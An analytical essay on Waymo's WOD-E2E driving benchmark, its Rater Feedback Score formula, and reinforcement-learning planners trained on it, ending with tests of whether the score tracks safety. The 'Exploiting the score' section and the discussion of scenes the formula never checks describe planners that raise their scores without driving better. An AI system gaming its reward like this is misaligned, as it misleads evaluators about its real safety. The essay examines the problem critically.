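Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has published human ratings of trajectories for scenes recorded on real roads, whereas the agents that learned from human judgements in the earlier experiments drove only in simulators. The ratings are part of a public benchmark for end-to-end driving, in which one network turns camera images directly into a trajectory. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, the rating procedure and the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), which compares a planned trajectory with up to three that raters have scored from 0 to 10. Researchers use RFS both to rank planners and as a reward for training them, so quirks in the formula can affect how the planners drive.

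### The scenes

The dataset contains 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each, chosen because they show unusual events, such as a deer on the road at night or a car driving against traffic at 70 mph. Xu and colleagues used rules and a large language model to search Waymo's driving logs for these events, and people then removed the ordinary scenes. When they tried this on 6.39 million miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and the human reviewers kept 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for the public challenge, gives 0.003%, which looks like a mistake.

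Waymo set aside 2,037 recordings for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. According to Waymo's dataset page, *End-to-End Driving*, the public rater labels cover one moment in each validation recording. Each moment has three rated trajectories, so there are about 1,400 public scores, compared with more than 140,000 in the online motorway study. Waymo keeps the test labels secret and uses them to score submissions.

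For each scene, the planner receives images from eight cameras, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and a command to go left, right or straight. It must output the car's position every quarter of a second for the next five seconds.

### From a recording to three scores

A labeller watches the whole recording, works out what the car should do, and looks for the earliest frame in which the problem is visible. The instructions also say to pick a frame where the car has already started to respond, for example by braking, because Xu and colleagues want to avoid a bias from the car's earlier motion. But the planner receives that motion as an input, so if the car is already braking, a planner could get a good score partly by continuing to brake.

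**Generating candidates.** An existing prediction model, such as Waymo's Wayformer, proposes up to 64 trajectories for that moment. Software groups them by driving decision, using features such as speed, acceleration and lane changes. It then takes a varied sample from each group, typically the leftmost, middle and rightmost trajectories. Usually fewer than 12 remain.

A rater picks three of these candidates. At least one must be good driving, and the other two should show different behaviour that may be worse. Raters don't draw trajectories themselves, so the best response can't get a score if it isn't among the candidates.

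**Scoring.** The rater sees the three trajectories in a tool with the camera images, the map and the other road users, including what those road users did next in the recording. Each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault:

| Criterion | Example of a fault | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision or near miss | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
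| Braking necessity | Sudden or overly cautious braking without need | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitating, or changing lanes for no reason | 1 |

Raters may deduct more when a trajectory has several faults at once.

In the example of the van parked before a blind bend, pulling out into the oncoming lane is unsafe, so it loses 2 points and scores 8. A rater who thinks that waiting behind the van involves both needless braking and needless hesitation deducts 1 point for each, so waiting also scores 8. The score alone doesn't show which of the two could cause a fatal crash.

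The rater's discretion doesn't necessarily fix this. Taken literally, the rubric allows extra deductions for combined faults, so a rater could lower the score for waiting but not for the wide pass. Raters may well score more sensibly than the written rule implies. Still, a trajectory with one fault of every type loses only 8 points under the standard deductions, leaving a score of 2.

Safety is therefore only one of five criteria behind each score, and RFS uses only the total.

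Unlike pairwise choices, the scores give some idea of whether a trajectory is acceptable, since a 10 means the rater found no faults. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory. The best of the three trajectories never scored below 6, but the third-best often did. However, a trajectory with a late reaction that leads to a near miss loses 2 + 2 points under the standard deductions and, with no other faults, still scores 6, so a 6 doesn't guarantee that the raters considered the driving safe.

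### How a new trajectory gets its score

Raters don't see the planner's trajectory, and it will rarely match a rated one exactly, so RFS scores it by how close it comes to the rated trajectories. Average displacement error would compare it with a single reference, although there may be several good ways around an obstacle. Scores such as NAVSIM's require the positions of everything the car could hit, which are hard to define for a flock of birds.

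RFS checks the trajectory at only two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Around each rated trajectory's position at that moment lies a rectangle called the trust region. Its basic limits in each direction are:

| | At 3 s | At 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways (lateral) | 1.0 m | 1.8 m |
| Forwards or backwards (longitudinal) | 4.0 m | 7.2 m |

The longitudinal limits are more generous because, as Waymo explains, distance is hard to judge from camera images. The limits also depend on the speed v, in metres per second, at which the rated trajectory starts. Multiply them by:

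- 0.5 if v is below 1.4
- 0.5 + 0.5 · (v − 1.4) / 9.6 if v is between 1.4 and 11
- 1 if v is 11 or more

A good reason to scale the limits with speed is that a small difference in speed or steering moves a fast car further from the reference than a slow one. *FROST-Drive* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead relates the two speeds to the danger for pedestrians. Few pedestrians die when hit at 1.4 m/s (5 km/h), while about 10% die at 11 m/s (40 km/h). This is a strange justification for the scaling, because the limits are twice as generous at the more dangerous speed.

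Next, divide each error by its limit and take the larger result:

D = max(lateral error / lateral limit, longitudinal error / longitudinal limit)

If s is the rater's score, the planned trajectory gets:

- s if D ≤ 1
- s · 0.1^(D − 1) if D > 1

Anywhere inside the trust region, the planner gets the full score. Outside it, the score drops tenfold each time D increases by 1.

Xu and colleagues then take the highest result from the three rated trajectories, average the values for 3 and 5 seconds, and raise the average to a floor of 4 if it is lower.

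The benchmark averages the scores within each of 11 categories, such as cyclists, construction and debris, and then averages the 11 results. A scene in a category with 20 scenes therefore counts five times as much as one in a category with 100.

Because of the floor, the scale effectively runs from 4 to 10. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that two general-purpose models with no driving training scored 5.40 and 5.59 on the validation scenes, while the trajectories the cars actually drove scored 8.13. The recordings include both human and autonomous driving, and Waymo doesn't label which is which, though some papers call 8.13 the human score.

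### A worked example

Suppose a rater gave 10 to a trajectory that continues straight at a steady 6.2 m/s (22 km/h). The scale factor is 0.5 + 0.5 · 4.8 / 9.6 = 0.75, so the limits are 0.75 m sideways and 3.0 m lengthways at 3 seconds, and 1.35 m and 5.4 m at 5 seconds.

The planner proposes a trajectory 0.3 m to the left of this one. After 1.5 seconds it starts to brake gently, at about 1.3 m/s². It is 1.5 m behind the rated trajectory at 3 seconds and 8.1 m behind at 5 seconds. In this example, the other two rated trajectories are too far away to matter.

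| | At 3 s | At 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral error / limit | 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.40 | 0.3 / 1.35 = 0.22 |
| Longitudinal error / limit | 1.5 / 3.0 = 0.50 | 8.1 / 5.4 = 1.50 |
| D | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Score | 10 | 10 · 0.1^0.5 = 3.16 |

The average is (10 + 3.16) / 2 = 6.58. This is above 4, so the floor makes no difference.

A rater who considered the braking unnecessary would have deducted 1 point. The formula deducts 3.42 because it measures distance from a good trajectory rather than how serious the fault is. If one of the other rated trajectories had braked similarly and received a 9, the planner would also have scored about 9, so the score depends heavily on which three trajectories the rater picked. The supplement to *WOD-E2E* shows several plans that lose points this way, including one that passes a cyclist more slowly than the best-rated trajectory, and describes such plans as generally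 still safe.

### Three descriptions of one score

The published descriptions of RFS differ on when to apply the floor. Xu and colleagues apply it after averaging, which gives 6.58 in the example. *NTR* (2026), which presents a planner tested on the benchmark, applies it separately at 3 and 5 seconds before averaging, so the 3.16 becomes 4 and the average rises to 7.0. The challenge page says only that trajectories "outside trust regions" get a floor score of 4, which is consistent with either order.

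The difference can be larger. Suppose a plan matches the 10-point trajectory at 3 seconds, but by 5 seconds it has left the road and is far from any rated trajectory. Its score is 5 if the floor is applied after averaging and 7 if it is applied before. Xu and colleagues introduced the metric, so their order is more likely to be correct, but only the official scoring code could confirm it.

Sources also differ on which rated trajectory determines a plan's score. Xu and colleagues use the one that gives the highest score, while the challenge page and Rowe and colleagues use the closest one. Suppose a car at 6.2 m/s has two rated trajectories 0.9 m apart. Raters gave the left one 10 and the right one 5, perhaps because it goes too close to a cyclist. A plan that runs between them, 0.6 m from the left one and 0.3 m from the right one, is inside both trust regions, so it gets 10 under the first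 rule and 5 under the second.

A team that writes its own version of RFS as a training reward may therefore train its planner on a slightly different score from the one the leaderboard uses.

### What the formula rewards

**All plans that are far from every rated trajectory get the same score.** If D is equal at both moments, a plan near a 10-point trajectory falls to the floor of 4 points at D = 1.4. In the worked example, a plan can be 0.75 m to the side at 3 seconds and keep all 10 points, but at 1.05 m or more it gets 4. Xu and colleagues show one plan that turns right when all the rated trajectories turn left, and another that drives fast through the gap between a rated lane change and a rated trajectory that stays in its lane. Both plans get 4. A careful stop would also get 4 if none of the three rated trajectories stopped.

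The minimum score of 4 makes it hard to learn from bad plans. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train on RFS, samples several plans for the same scene and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If eight plans all score 4, none is above average, even if seven would crash and the eighth is almost right. The planner learns nothing from that scene until one plan gets close enough to a rated trajectory to score more than 4.

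Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by training on D itself, averaged over all the points of the trajectory. D keeps falling as a plan gets closer to the reference, however far away it starts. But their training formula contains no rater scores, so it rewards a plan only for being close to the reference. The trust-region limits determine how much each error counts.

**The score floor removes the differences among low ratings.** Xu and colleagues' formula has a floor of 4, so a plan that exactly copies a trajectory rated 1 gets the same score as a copy of one rated 3 or a plan that resembles none of the rated trajectories. A planner trained on RFS therefore can't learn the raters' distinction between bad and terrible driving. The challenge page can also be read as applying the floor only outside the trust regions. In that case, copying a trajectory rated 1 would earn 1, and the planner could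 raise its score to 4 by going almost anywhere else.

A planner can score higher by copying a mediocre trajectory than by driving well. If it copies a trajectory rated 5, which is below the raters' minimum for safe and feasible driving, it gets 5, while a careful stop that nobody rated gets 4.

The score depends on the trajectory only at 3 and 5 seconds. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that a plan can drift at other times as long as it is inside the trust regions at those two moments. They therefore train on a modified score that also covers 1, 2 and 4 seconds.

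Taking the highest score at each moment makes the gap worse. Suppose a box lies in the road 4 seconds ahead of the car. Two rated trajectories scored 10, one passing the box on the left and the other on the right. A plan that is on the left at 3 seconds and on the right at 5 seconds drives over the box in between, but it still scores 10 because it matches a 10-point trajectory at both times.

**Within a trust region, a plan doesn't score higher for being closer to the rated trajectory.** For example, a rated trajectory might start at 30 km/h and pass a cyclist at the 5-second mark with 1.5 m to spare. For that starting speed, the lateral limit at 5 seconds is 1.8 · 0.86 = 1.55 m. A plan that passes 1.5 m closer would touch the cyclist and still get the full score, provided it is also inside the region at 3 seconds. Training a planner on RFS alone therefore doesn't reward it for keeping the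 extra distance that the rater approved of.

This example is invented, but *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) found a real plan in the validation scenes that heads for the edge of the road and scores 10.

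## Planners trained on rater scores

People take some time to score a trajectory, but once they have rated a scene, a computer can apply the RFS formula to new plans for it almost instantly. The same scene can therefore be used for training thousands of times. Only 479 scenes have public ratings, though, so a planner can memorise them. Planners trained on these scenes usually score higher, but on scenes outside the training set the gains range from almost nothing to about half a point.

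### Learning from a group of plans

Most of the teams use GRPO. One training step goes like this:

1. The planner, which includes some randomness, generates several plans for a scene.
2. The formula gives each plan a reward R, here its RFS.
3. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage A, which is positive for plans above the group's average and negative for plans below it.
4. Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and plans with a negative advantage less likely.

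The advantage is:

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero.

Suppose a box lies in the lane. Raters gave 9 to a trajectory that slows down and steers around it, and 7 to one that steers around it at full speed. The planner samples four plans:

| Plan | RFS | RFS − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: slows and steers around the box | 9 | +3 | +1.41 |
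| B: steers around it at full speed | 7 | +1 | +0.47 |
| C: stops before the box | 4 | −2 | −0.94 |
| D: drives over the box | 4 | −2 | −0.94 |

The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2.12, so plan A's advantage is 3 / 2.12 = 1.41. Training strongly reinforces plan A and slightly reinforces plan B. It discourages plans C and D equally, because none of the rated trajectories stopped and both plans get the minimum score of 4.

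GRPO compares each plan's score with the average for its group, so it doesn't need a separate estimate of how hard a scene is. A plan that scores 7 counts as good if the others in its group score 4, and as bad if they score 9.

GRPO also limits how far one group can change the planner. In the version Lu and colleagues use, making a plan with a positive advantage more likely stops improving the training objective once the plan is 1.2 times as likely as before. For a plan with a negative advantage, making it less likely stops helping once it is 0.8 times as likely as before. A separate penalty keeps the planner close to its version from before reinforcement learning.

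The planner can learn as little from a group of good plans as from a group that all score 4. If all four plans slow down and steer around the box in almost the same way, they all score 9 and every advantage is zero, even if the planner could have driven much better.

Plans at the edge of a trust region can harm training. If two of them score 9 and two score 8.98, the mean is 8.99, the standard deviation is 0.01, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Scores of 9, 9, 4 and 4 would give the same advantages. Training therefore pushes the planner as strongly over a difference of about a centimetre in position as it would over a difference in driving decisions.

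### A small gain from 479 scenes

Poutine, the planner by Rowe and colleagues, topped the leaderboard of Waymo's 2025 challenge. It is a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Poutine's output includes the coordinates of a trajectory. The researchers first trained it to reproduce recorded drives, using 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours from Waymo's dataset. They then ran GRPO for 2,000 steps on the 479 rated scenes, with eight plans per group, using each scene at least 16 times on average. The reward combined RFS with a bonus for formatting the trajectory correctly.

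The test score rose from 7.91 to 7.99. *NTR* reports two submissions of the same planner that differed only in the random seed, and they scored 7.998 and 7.945. A gain of 0.08 from a single run is therefore not much larger than the difference that chance alone can make. Rowe and colleagues have some further evidence from repeating the training on 416 of the scenes and testing on the other 63, where two versions of the planner both improved.

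The earlier training on recorded drives made a bigger difference. Before reinforcement learning, Poutine scored 8.12 on the validation scenes. It scored 7.95 when trained without the Japanese drives and 7.94 when trained without the automatically written captions that explain each drive.

AutoVLA, another vision-language planner trained with GRPO, used average displacement error as its reward on Waymo's scenes. Every recording includes the trajectory the car drove, so this reward needs no raters and works on the whole training set. But it trains the planner to match that one trajectory even when raters would accept several. AutoVLA scored 7.557 on the test scenes, well below Poutine's score.

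The two planners differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't show that RFS is the better reward. When Lu and colleagues adapted AutoVLA and trained it with an RFS reward, its score on held-out scenes rose only from 6.744 to 6.787.

### Spreading the plans over eight intents

Lu and colleagues think such gains are small because the sampled plans are too alike. A planner usually learns from one recorded trajectory per scene, so its plans tend to be slight variations on that trajectory.

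To test this, they sampled up to 128 plans per scene from each of four existing planners and kept only the plan with the highest RFS. The selected plans still averaged less than 8.13, the score of the trajectories the cars actually drove. GRPO has little to reinforce if the best of a planner's sampled plans scores no higher than the recorded trajectory.

The DIAL method (May 2026) gives the planner eight driving intents: cruise, change lane to the left or right, turn left or right, make a U-turn, accelerate, and decelerate. Simple rules assign one of these to each recorded drive, based on its shape and speed. The planner learns to produce a trajectory for a given intent. The researchers sometimes hide the intent during training, so the planner also learns to plan without one. They can then compare its outputs with and without the intent and exaggerate the difference, which spreads the plans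 further apart.

With plans pooled from all eight intents, the best of 128 averaged 9.14. A car on the road couldn't reach this score, because picking the best plan requires the raters' answers. But the score shows that the pool now contains plans worth learning from.

For GRPO, the researchers sample two plans for each intent, so every group has 16 plans. In the box example, each group would include plans that brake and plans that change lanes, whatever the planner would normally do. While the car is driving, a small network predicts the right intent and the planner produces one trajectory for it.

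Lu and colleagues trained on 338 rated scenes and held out 100 for testing. DIAL scored 8.211 on those 100. Its score before reinforcement learning was 7.681 according to the paper's abstract and 7.696 according to its table, so the gain is 0.53 or 0.52.

They also tried groups of 16 plans that all shared one intent, which they took from the recorded drive, the best-rated trajectory, or the small network's prediction, or chose at random. The best held-out scores were between 7.73 and 7.99, and all four versions got worse as training continued. Random choice did best, which fits the idea that variety helps.

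The exact size of DIAL's gain is uncertain because the researchers picked the version of the planner that scored highest on the same 100 scenes. If scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points across scenes, an average over 100 scenes has a standard error of about 0.2. The before-and-after comparison is more precise because both scores come from the same scenes. But scores also varied between similar settings, with 7.96, 8.21, 8.09 and 8.03 for one, two, three and four sampled plans per intent. An improvement is likely, but it would probably be smaller on new scenes.

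### Exploiting the score

A planner trained on RFS can raise its score without driving better, and Lu and colleagues identify two ways this can happen. First, a plan can drift at moments RFS doesn't check. Second, because RFS counts only the best match among the rated trajectories, the planner can aim for whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to reach in each training scene. It can therefore learn where the targets are in 338 scenes without learning how to choose between manoeuvres.

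They therefore changed the reward for training but kept standard RFS for testing. The new reward checks the plan every second, and also replaces the best match with a weighted sum over the rated trajectories:

reward at one moment = w₁y₁d₁ + w₂y₂d₂ + w₃y₃d₃

Here y is a trajectory's rating, and d measures how close the plan is to it: 1 inside the trust region and less outside. The weights depend only on the ratings:

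w₁ = e^(τ·y₁) / (e^(τ·y₁) + e^(τ·y₂) + e^(τ·y₃))

The setting τ controls how much of the weight goes to the best-rated trajectory. With ratings of 10, 8 and 5 and τ = 0.3, the weights are 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13. If a plan is too far from the other trajectories for them to matter, its rewards at one moment are:

| The plan matches | Standard RFS | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only the trajectory rated 10 | 10 | 5.6 |
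| Only the trajectory rated 8 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Only the trajectory rated 5 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Both the 10 and the 8 | 10 | 8.1 |

The planner can't change the weights by moving towards an easier trajectory, and it now loses more than half of the reward if it follows the trajectory rated 8. The published formula also has no floor of 4. If the code matches the formula, GRPO can distinguish a plan that nearly reaches a trust region from one that is far away.

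However, every term in the sum is positive, so resembling bad driving never lowers a plan's reward. If the trajectories rated 10 and 5 lie close together, a plan that matches both gets a reward of 6.3, more than the 5.6 for a plan that matches only the trajectory rated 10.

To find out which change helped, Lu and colleagues trained versions of DIAL with different rewards:

| Training reward | Moments checked | Best held-out RFS |
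|---|---|---|
| Best match | 3 and 5 s | 7.990 |
| Best match | 1 to 5 s | 7.965 |
| Weighted sum, τ = 1 | 3 and 5 s | 8.147 |
| Weighted sum, τ = 1 | 1 to 5 s | 8.130 |
| Weighted sum, τ = 0.3 | 1 to 5 s | 8.211 |

The weighted sum added about 0.16, while checking more moments made no clear difference. The extra checks may still have helped, since standard RFS doesn't measure improvements at the extra moments. Lu and colleagues would need a different test to find out whether their planner stopped drifting between those moments.

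### Gains that stay in the training scenes

Lu and colleagues also trained four other planners with an RFS reward on the same 338 scenes. The next table compares each planner's score on the 100 held-out scenes with its score on all 438 scenes, including the training scenes. The "after" scores come from the version of each planner that scored best on the held-out scenes.

| Planner | Held-out: before → after | Full set: before → after |
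|---|---|---|
| WAM-Flow | 5.547 → 5.634 (+0.087) | 5.757 → 6.111 (+0.354) |
| Curious-VLA | 5.808 → 5.954 (+0.146) | 5.827 → 7.157 (+1.330) |
| AutoVLA | 6.744 → 6.787 (+0.043) | 6.809 → 6.780 (−0.029) |
| ReCogDrive | 7.399 → 7.714 (+0.315) | 7.244 → 7.543 (+0.299) |
| DIAL | 7.696 → 8.211 (+0.515) | 7.369 → 8.631 (+1.262) |

Nearly all of Curious-VLA's gain on the full set, which appears larger than DIAL's, comes from the scenes it trained on. If RFS were a simple average over scenes, Curious-VLA's score would have risen by about 1.7 points on the 338 training scenes, and only about a tenth of that carried over to new scenes. By the same estimate, DIAL's score rose by about 1.5 points on the training scenes, and about a third of that carried over. These figures are rough because RFS actually averages over scene categories.

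Planners overfit like this when they learn details of the training examples that don't apply elsewhere. A few hundred scenes with three rated trajectories each are few enough to memorise. But ReCogDrive improved by about the same amount on both sets, so overfitting isn't inevitable.

Training for too long can also make a planner worse, even while its training score improves. In the version of DIAL where a network predicted a single intent for the whole group, the score on the training scenes kept rising, to 8.156, while the held-out score fell.

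### The best current scores

The highest published test score is 8.135, which Seo and Joa (2026) reported in October in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* A month later, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) reported 8.110 for *GGDriver*. The best score before these two was 8.079, from *DriveMA* (2026), a vision-language planner that also uses reinforcement learning.

| Planner | Test RFS | Training |
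|---|---|---|
| Seo and Joa | 8.135 | Existing planner plus a small controller trained on rated scenes |
| GGDriver (Sun and colleagues) | 8.110 | Imitation, plus a scorer trained on RFS |
| *DriveMA* | 8.079 | Reinforcement learning |
| *NTR*, two models combined | 8.046 | Imitation, plus a learned scorer |
| Poutine (Rowe and colleagues) | 7.986 | GRPO with RFS as the reward |
| AutoVLA | 7.557 | GRPO with displacement error as the reward |

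The top two planners are 0.025 apart, less than half the difference between the two copies of *NTR*, so their order could easily be due to chance.

DIAL's score of 8.211 doesn't belong in this table because it comes from validation scenes, where scores can be higher than on the test. Before reinforcement learning, Poutine scored 8.12 on validation and 7.91 on the test. Seo and Joa's system scored 8.303 on held-out validation scenes and 8.135 on the test.

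Raters influence which trajectory GGDriver chooses, although Sun and colleagues describe it as a pure imitation planner. It proposes 64 trajectories and chooses one using a scorer that learned to predict RFS. For each trajectory, the scorer focuses on the parts of the camera images that show where the car would drive, such as the crossing at the end of a left turn.

Seo and Joa leave an existing planner, Alpamayo 1.5, unchanged. Alpamayo writes out its reasoning and then builds a trajectory in ten steps. If the reasoning calls for a lane change where there is no lane, the trajectory may follow it anyway. Seo and Joa's controller decides at each step how much the reasoning should count:

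step = v₀ + w · (v₁ − v₀)

Here v₀ is the step Alpamayo would take without its reasoning, and v₁ is the step it would take with it. Setting the weight w to 0 removes the reasoning's effect, 1 leaves Alpamayo unchanged, and 2 doubles the effect.

The controller was trained by trying each of seven weights at each of 10 steps, letting Alpamayo finish the trajectory, and calculating its RFS. One pass over only 120 rated scenes therefore gives 120 × 10 × 7 = 8,400 scored trajectories. This makes good use of a few ratings, but the gain was small. On 358 held-out scenes, the score rose from 8.236 to 8.303, while a version trained with a GRPO-style method reached 8.249. Most of the score therefore comes from Alpamayo itself.

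RFS is an open-loop score, so none of these gains shows that a car would drive better. Seo and Joa tested a controller in a closed-loop simulator, where it passed 262 of 300 scenes and caused seven collisions, while unmodified Alpamayo passed 252 and caused 13. But they had trained that controller to stay close to recorded trajectories in the simulator, not to raise RFS. *NTR* reports running its planner on a real vehicle, but states that the planner's closed-loop safety in rare situations "remains to be established".

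### Letting software do the judging

When human ratings are scarce, an AI model can judge trajectories instead. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) had a planner generate 12 trajectories for each scene and drew them on a top-down map. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, used the map and the camera images to describe the scene, list possible hazards and pick one trajectory. Each choice gives 11 preference pairs, each ranking the chosen trajectory above one of the others.

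The planner then learns from the pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Like PreSa, DPO has no separate reward model and scores each trajectory by how much more likely the planner is to produce it than before training. Training widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected trajectories.

The researchers compared several kinds of training, using RFS as the test:

| Training | RFS |
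|---|---|
| None (starting planner) | 7.29 |
| Gemini's preferences | 7.44 |
| Copying the raters' favourite trajectory | 7.84 |
| Copying, then the raters' preferences | 8.01 |
| Copying, then Gemini's preferences | 8.16 |

These scores are not comparable with the test scores above, because the planner learned from Waymo's internal data and received road maps and traffic-light states.

Training the planner to copy the raters' favourite trajectory raised the score by 0.55, while training on Gemini's preferences alone raised it by 0.15. The best result used both methods, so it still depends on human ratings. After the copying step, Gemini's preferences raised the score more than the raters' preferences did, but Gemini supplied 11 pairs per scene and the raters supplied three. Giving Gemini the same three trajectories as the raters would show whether its judgement or the number of pairs made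 the difference.

The evidence that Gemini judges driving as raters do is weak. The trajectories it picked scored 7.30 on average, while those the planner considered most likely scored 7.23. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues illustrate their planner's improvement with a pedestrian who has almost finished crossing the road. The other planners are cautious, while theirs drives on more efficiently. Raters may well prefer this, but a higher RFS doesn't show that it is as safe as the more cautious driving.

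*DriveReward* trains a network to score trajectories, but uses no human judgements. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated most of the training labels with formulas for collisions, leaving the road, progress, time to collision, comfort and following the route. For traffic law, they used scores from Qwen3.5, another general-purpose model, which gave 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. The network's answers about collisions matched the labels 80.6% of the time.

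The researchers used this network as a reward for a planner and tested the planner in closed loop, in the CARLA simulator:

| Reward | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting planner) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Learned reward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Formulas | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Formulas plus learned route and law scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

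All three rewards improved the driving, and the learned reward came fairly close to the formulas it imitates. The learned reward is useful where the formulas can't run because nobody has labelled the positions of other vehicles. But comfort fell as the driving improved. This may be because the comfort label was nearly always 1 in the training data. If every plan in a group gets the same comfort score, that score can't push GRPO toward smoother plans. Passengers would notice jerky driving immediately, so human ratings could have helped.

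Formulas can also produce far more examples than raters can. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) generated variations on recorded drives and scored them in a simulator. They kept 2.61 million good alternatives for 95,998 scenes. In 55% of these scenes, at least one alternative outscored the human driver, mostly by making more progress. The formula defines what counts as better, so a higher score doesn't show that a passenger would prefer the alternative. The other cars in the simulator also followed their recorded paths, so they couldn't brake or swerve in response to a more assertive plan.

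### Learning from drivers who take over

Drivers who supervise an automated car judge it continuously and take the wheel when they are unhappy enough. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) used 11,162 of these takeovers from Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording covers the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after the takeover.

Drivers may take over without feeling in danger, so takeovers, like Waymo's ratings, reflect other complaints as well as safety concerns. About 36% of the recordings involved navigation, such as a car failing to turn right, while 22% involved avoiding obstacles.

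Drivers' corrections can also be mistimed. If a driver reacts late to a pedestrian, a planner that copies the driver learns to react late too. Ren and colleagues therefore made five new trajectories from each correction by starting it between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier. Some of these no longer fitted the road, and some takeovers had been unnecessary, so the researchers also included the planner's own 32 plans and three random variations of each. Adding the recorded trajectory brought the total to 134 candidates.

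A scoring network learns to rank the candidate trajectories. For ordinary driving and for driving after a takeover, it learns to prefer the candidate closest to what the car did. For the six seconds before a takeover, it learns to lower the score of the recorded trajectory relative to the alternatives. The training doesn't label any alternative as the best one, because a takeover shows that something was wrong but not which alternative would have been right.

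The planner then trains on the recorded trajectories again, but during the six seconds before a takeover, the best candidate replaces the recorded trajectory if it scores more than 0.1 higher. This happened about a third of the time. Without these restrictions, the network replaced 78% of the trajectories, and the planner did slightly worse.

The tests ran in closed loop, in simulated scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. A run counts as a success if the car avoids collisions with objects and curbs and passes other automatic checks. In 587 scenes, the success rate rose from 70.9% to 81.6%, or about 63 more scenes. Copying the drivers directly gave 75.3%. The 63-scene gain is too large to be chance, and no human opinion affects the count. However, the surrounding traffic replays its recorded movements, so it can't react when the car does something new.

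These closed-loop results are evidence that human judgements of real driving can improve a planner, although the judgements are takeovers rather than ratings. The success rate rose from 43% to 72% in unprotected left turns, but only from 41% to 51% when the car had to get around an obstacle with traffic coming the other way.

The method also treats the absence of a takeover as approval. If a driver sees no danger in swinging wide around the parked van before the blind bend, they will let the car continue, and the planner will learn the maneuver as normal driving.

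## Tests of whether rater scores track safe driving

Training a planner on RFS makes the car safer only if plans with higher scores are safer. Checking this requires a separate measure of safety. Waymo used a simulator and found that its results agreed well with RFS. Another team asked people to look for hazards, and they found many, even in plans with high scores.

### Replaying rated trajectories

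Xu and colleagues replayed recorded scenes in the Waymax simulator. They made the car follow a rated trajectory exactly, while other road users could react to the car. The simulator measured collisions, progress, and whether the car left the road, left its route or drove the wrong way. The researchers then checked how often the trajectory with the best RFS was also the best on these measures.

The rater scores and the simulator agreed 82% of the time. ADE, which favours the trajectory closest to the recorded drive, agreed with the simulator 51% of the time. Random guessing would agree about 33% of the time if each choice was among a scene's three rated trajectories.

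This is good evidence that raters can recognise the best of several trajectories. But the raters had deliberately picked three that differed, including at least one good one, so the best may have been easy to spot. Two similar plans from strong planners are harder to tell apart.

The 82% isn't purely a measure of safety either. If none of the three trajectories hits anything and one makes more progress, RFS and the simulator could both pick that one, although all three were equally safe. The other 18% could come from collisions that raters failed to foresee or from small differences in progress. Xu and colleagues would need separate results for collisions to show that RFS is, as they call it, "a reliable proxy for closed-loop safety".

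A score can agree well with a closed-loop benchmark mainly because both reward progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. NAVSIM's overall score ranked the planners almost as Bench2Drive did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Within the NAVSIM score, the progress component had a correlation of 0.83 and collision avoidance only 0.45. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in the closed-loop test, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. Eight planners is a very small sample, and their collision scores differed little, ranging only from 97.8 to 99.5.

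Displacement error was a much worse predictor of the closed-loop score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two across seven planners, but the numbers in their table give −0.14. With so few planners, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

Waymo's replay isn't a full closed-loop test either, because the car followed a fixed path and no planner had to handle situations created by its own driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this as one reason why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree.

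### RFS compared with displacement error

Xu and colleagues also compared RFS with ADE across 19 submissions to Waymo's leaderboard and found only a mild correlation. The planner WayNet had one of the best ADEs, at 2.8 metres, but a lower RFS than most. Another, HMVLM, had a worse ADE than many but one of the higher RFS values. The two scores measure different things. The difference could reflect safety, but it could also reflect efficiency, or chance in which three trajectories the raters picked.

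In a further check, Xu and colleagues improved a simple planner step by step and watched its RFS:

| Planner | RFS |
|---|---|
| Starting version | 7.14 |
| + training on Waymo's unusual scenes | 7.22 |
| + images from several cameras | 7.30 |
| + sampling several answers | 7.39 |

RFS rose with every improvement. Each step is only slightly larger than the 0.05 difference between two copies of *NTR* with different random seeds, but the total gain of 0.25 is more convincing evidence that RFS rises with changes that researchers expect to help. The experiment did not measure whether those changes made the driving safer.

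### Looking for added threats

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* presents FluidTest, which asks people about danger more directly. The question is whether a planner's trajectory adds a threat that the recorded drive avoided. The test works like this:

1. An annotator sees both trajectories drawn on the camera images and can play back the previous second.
2. The annotator answers "yes", "no" or "not sure". This takes about five to seven seconds on average.
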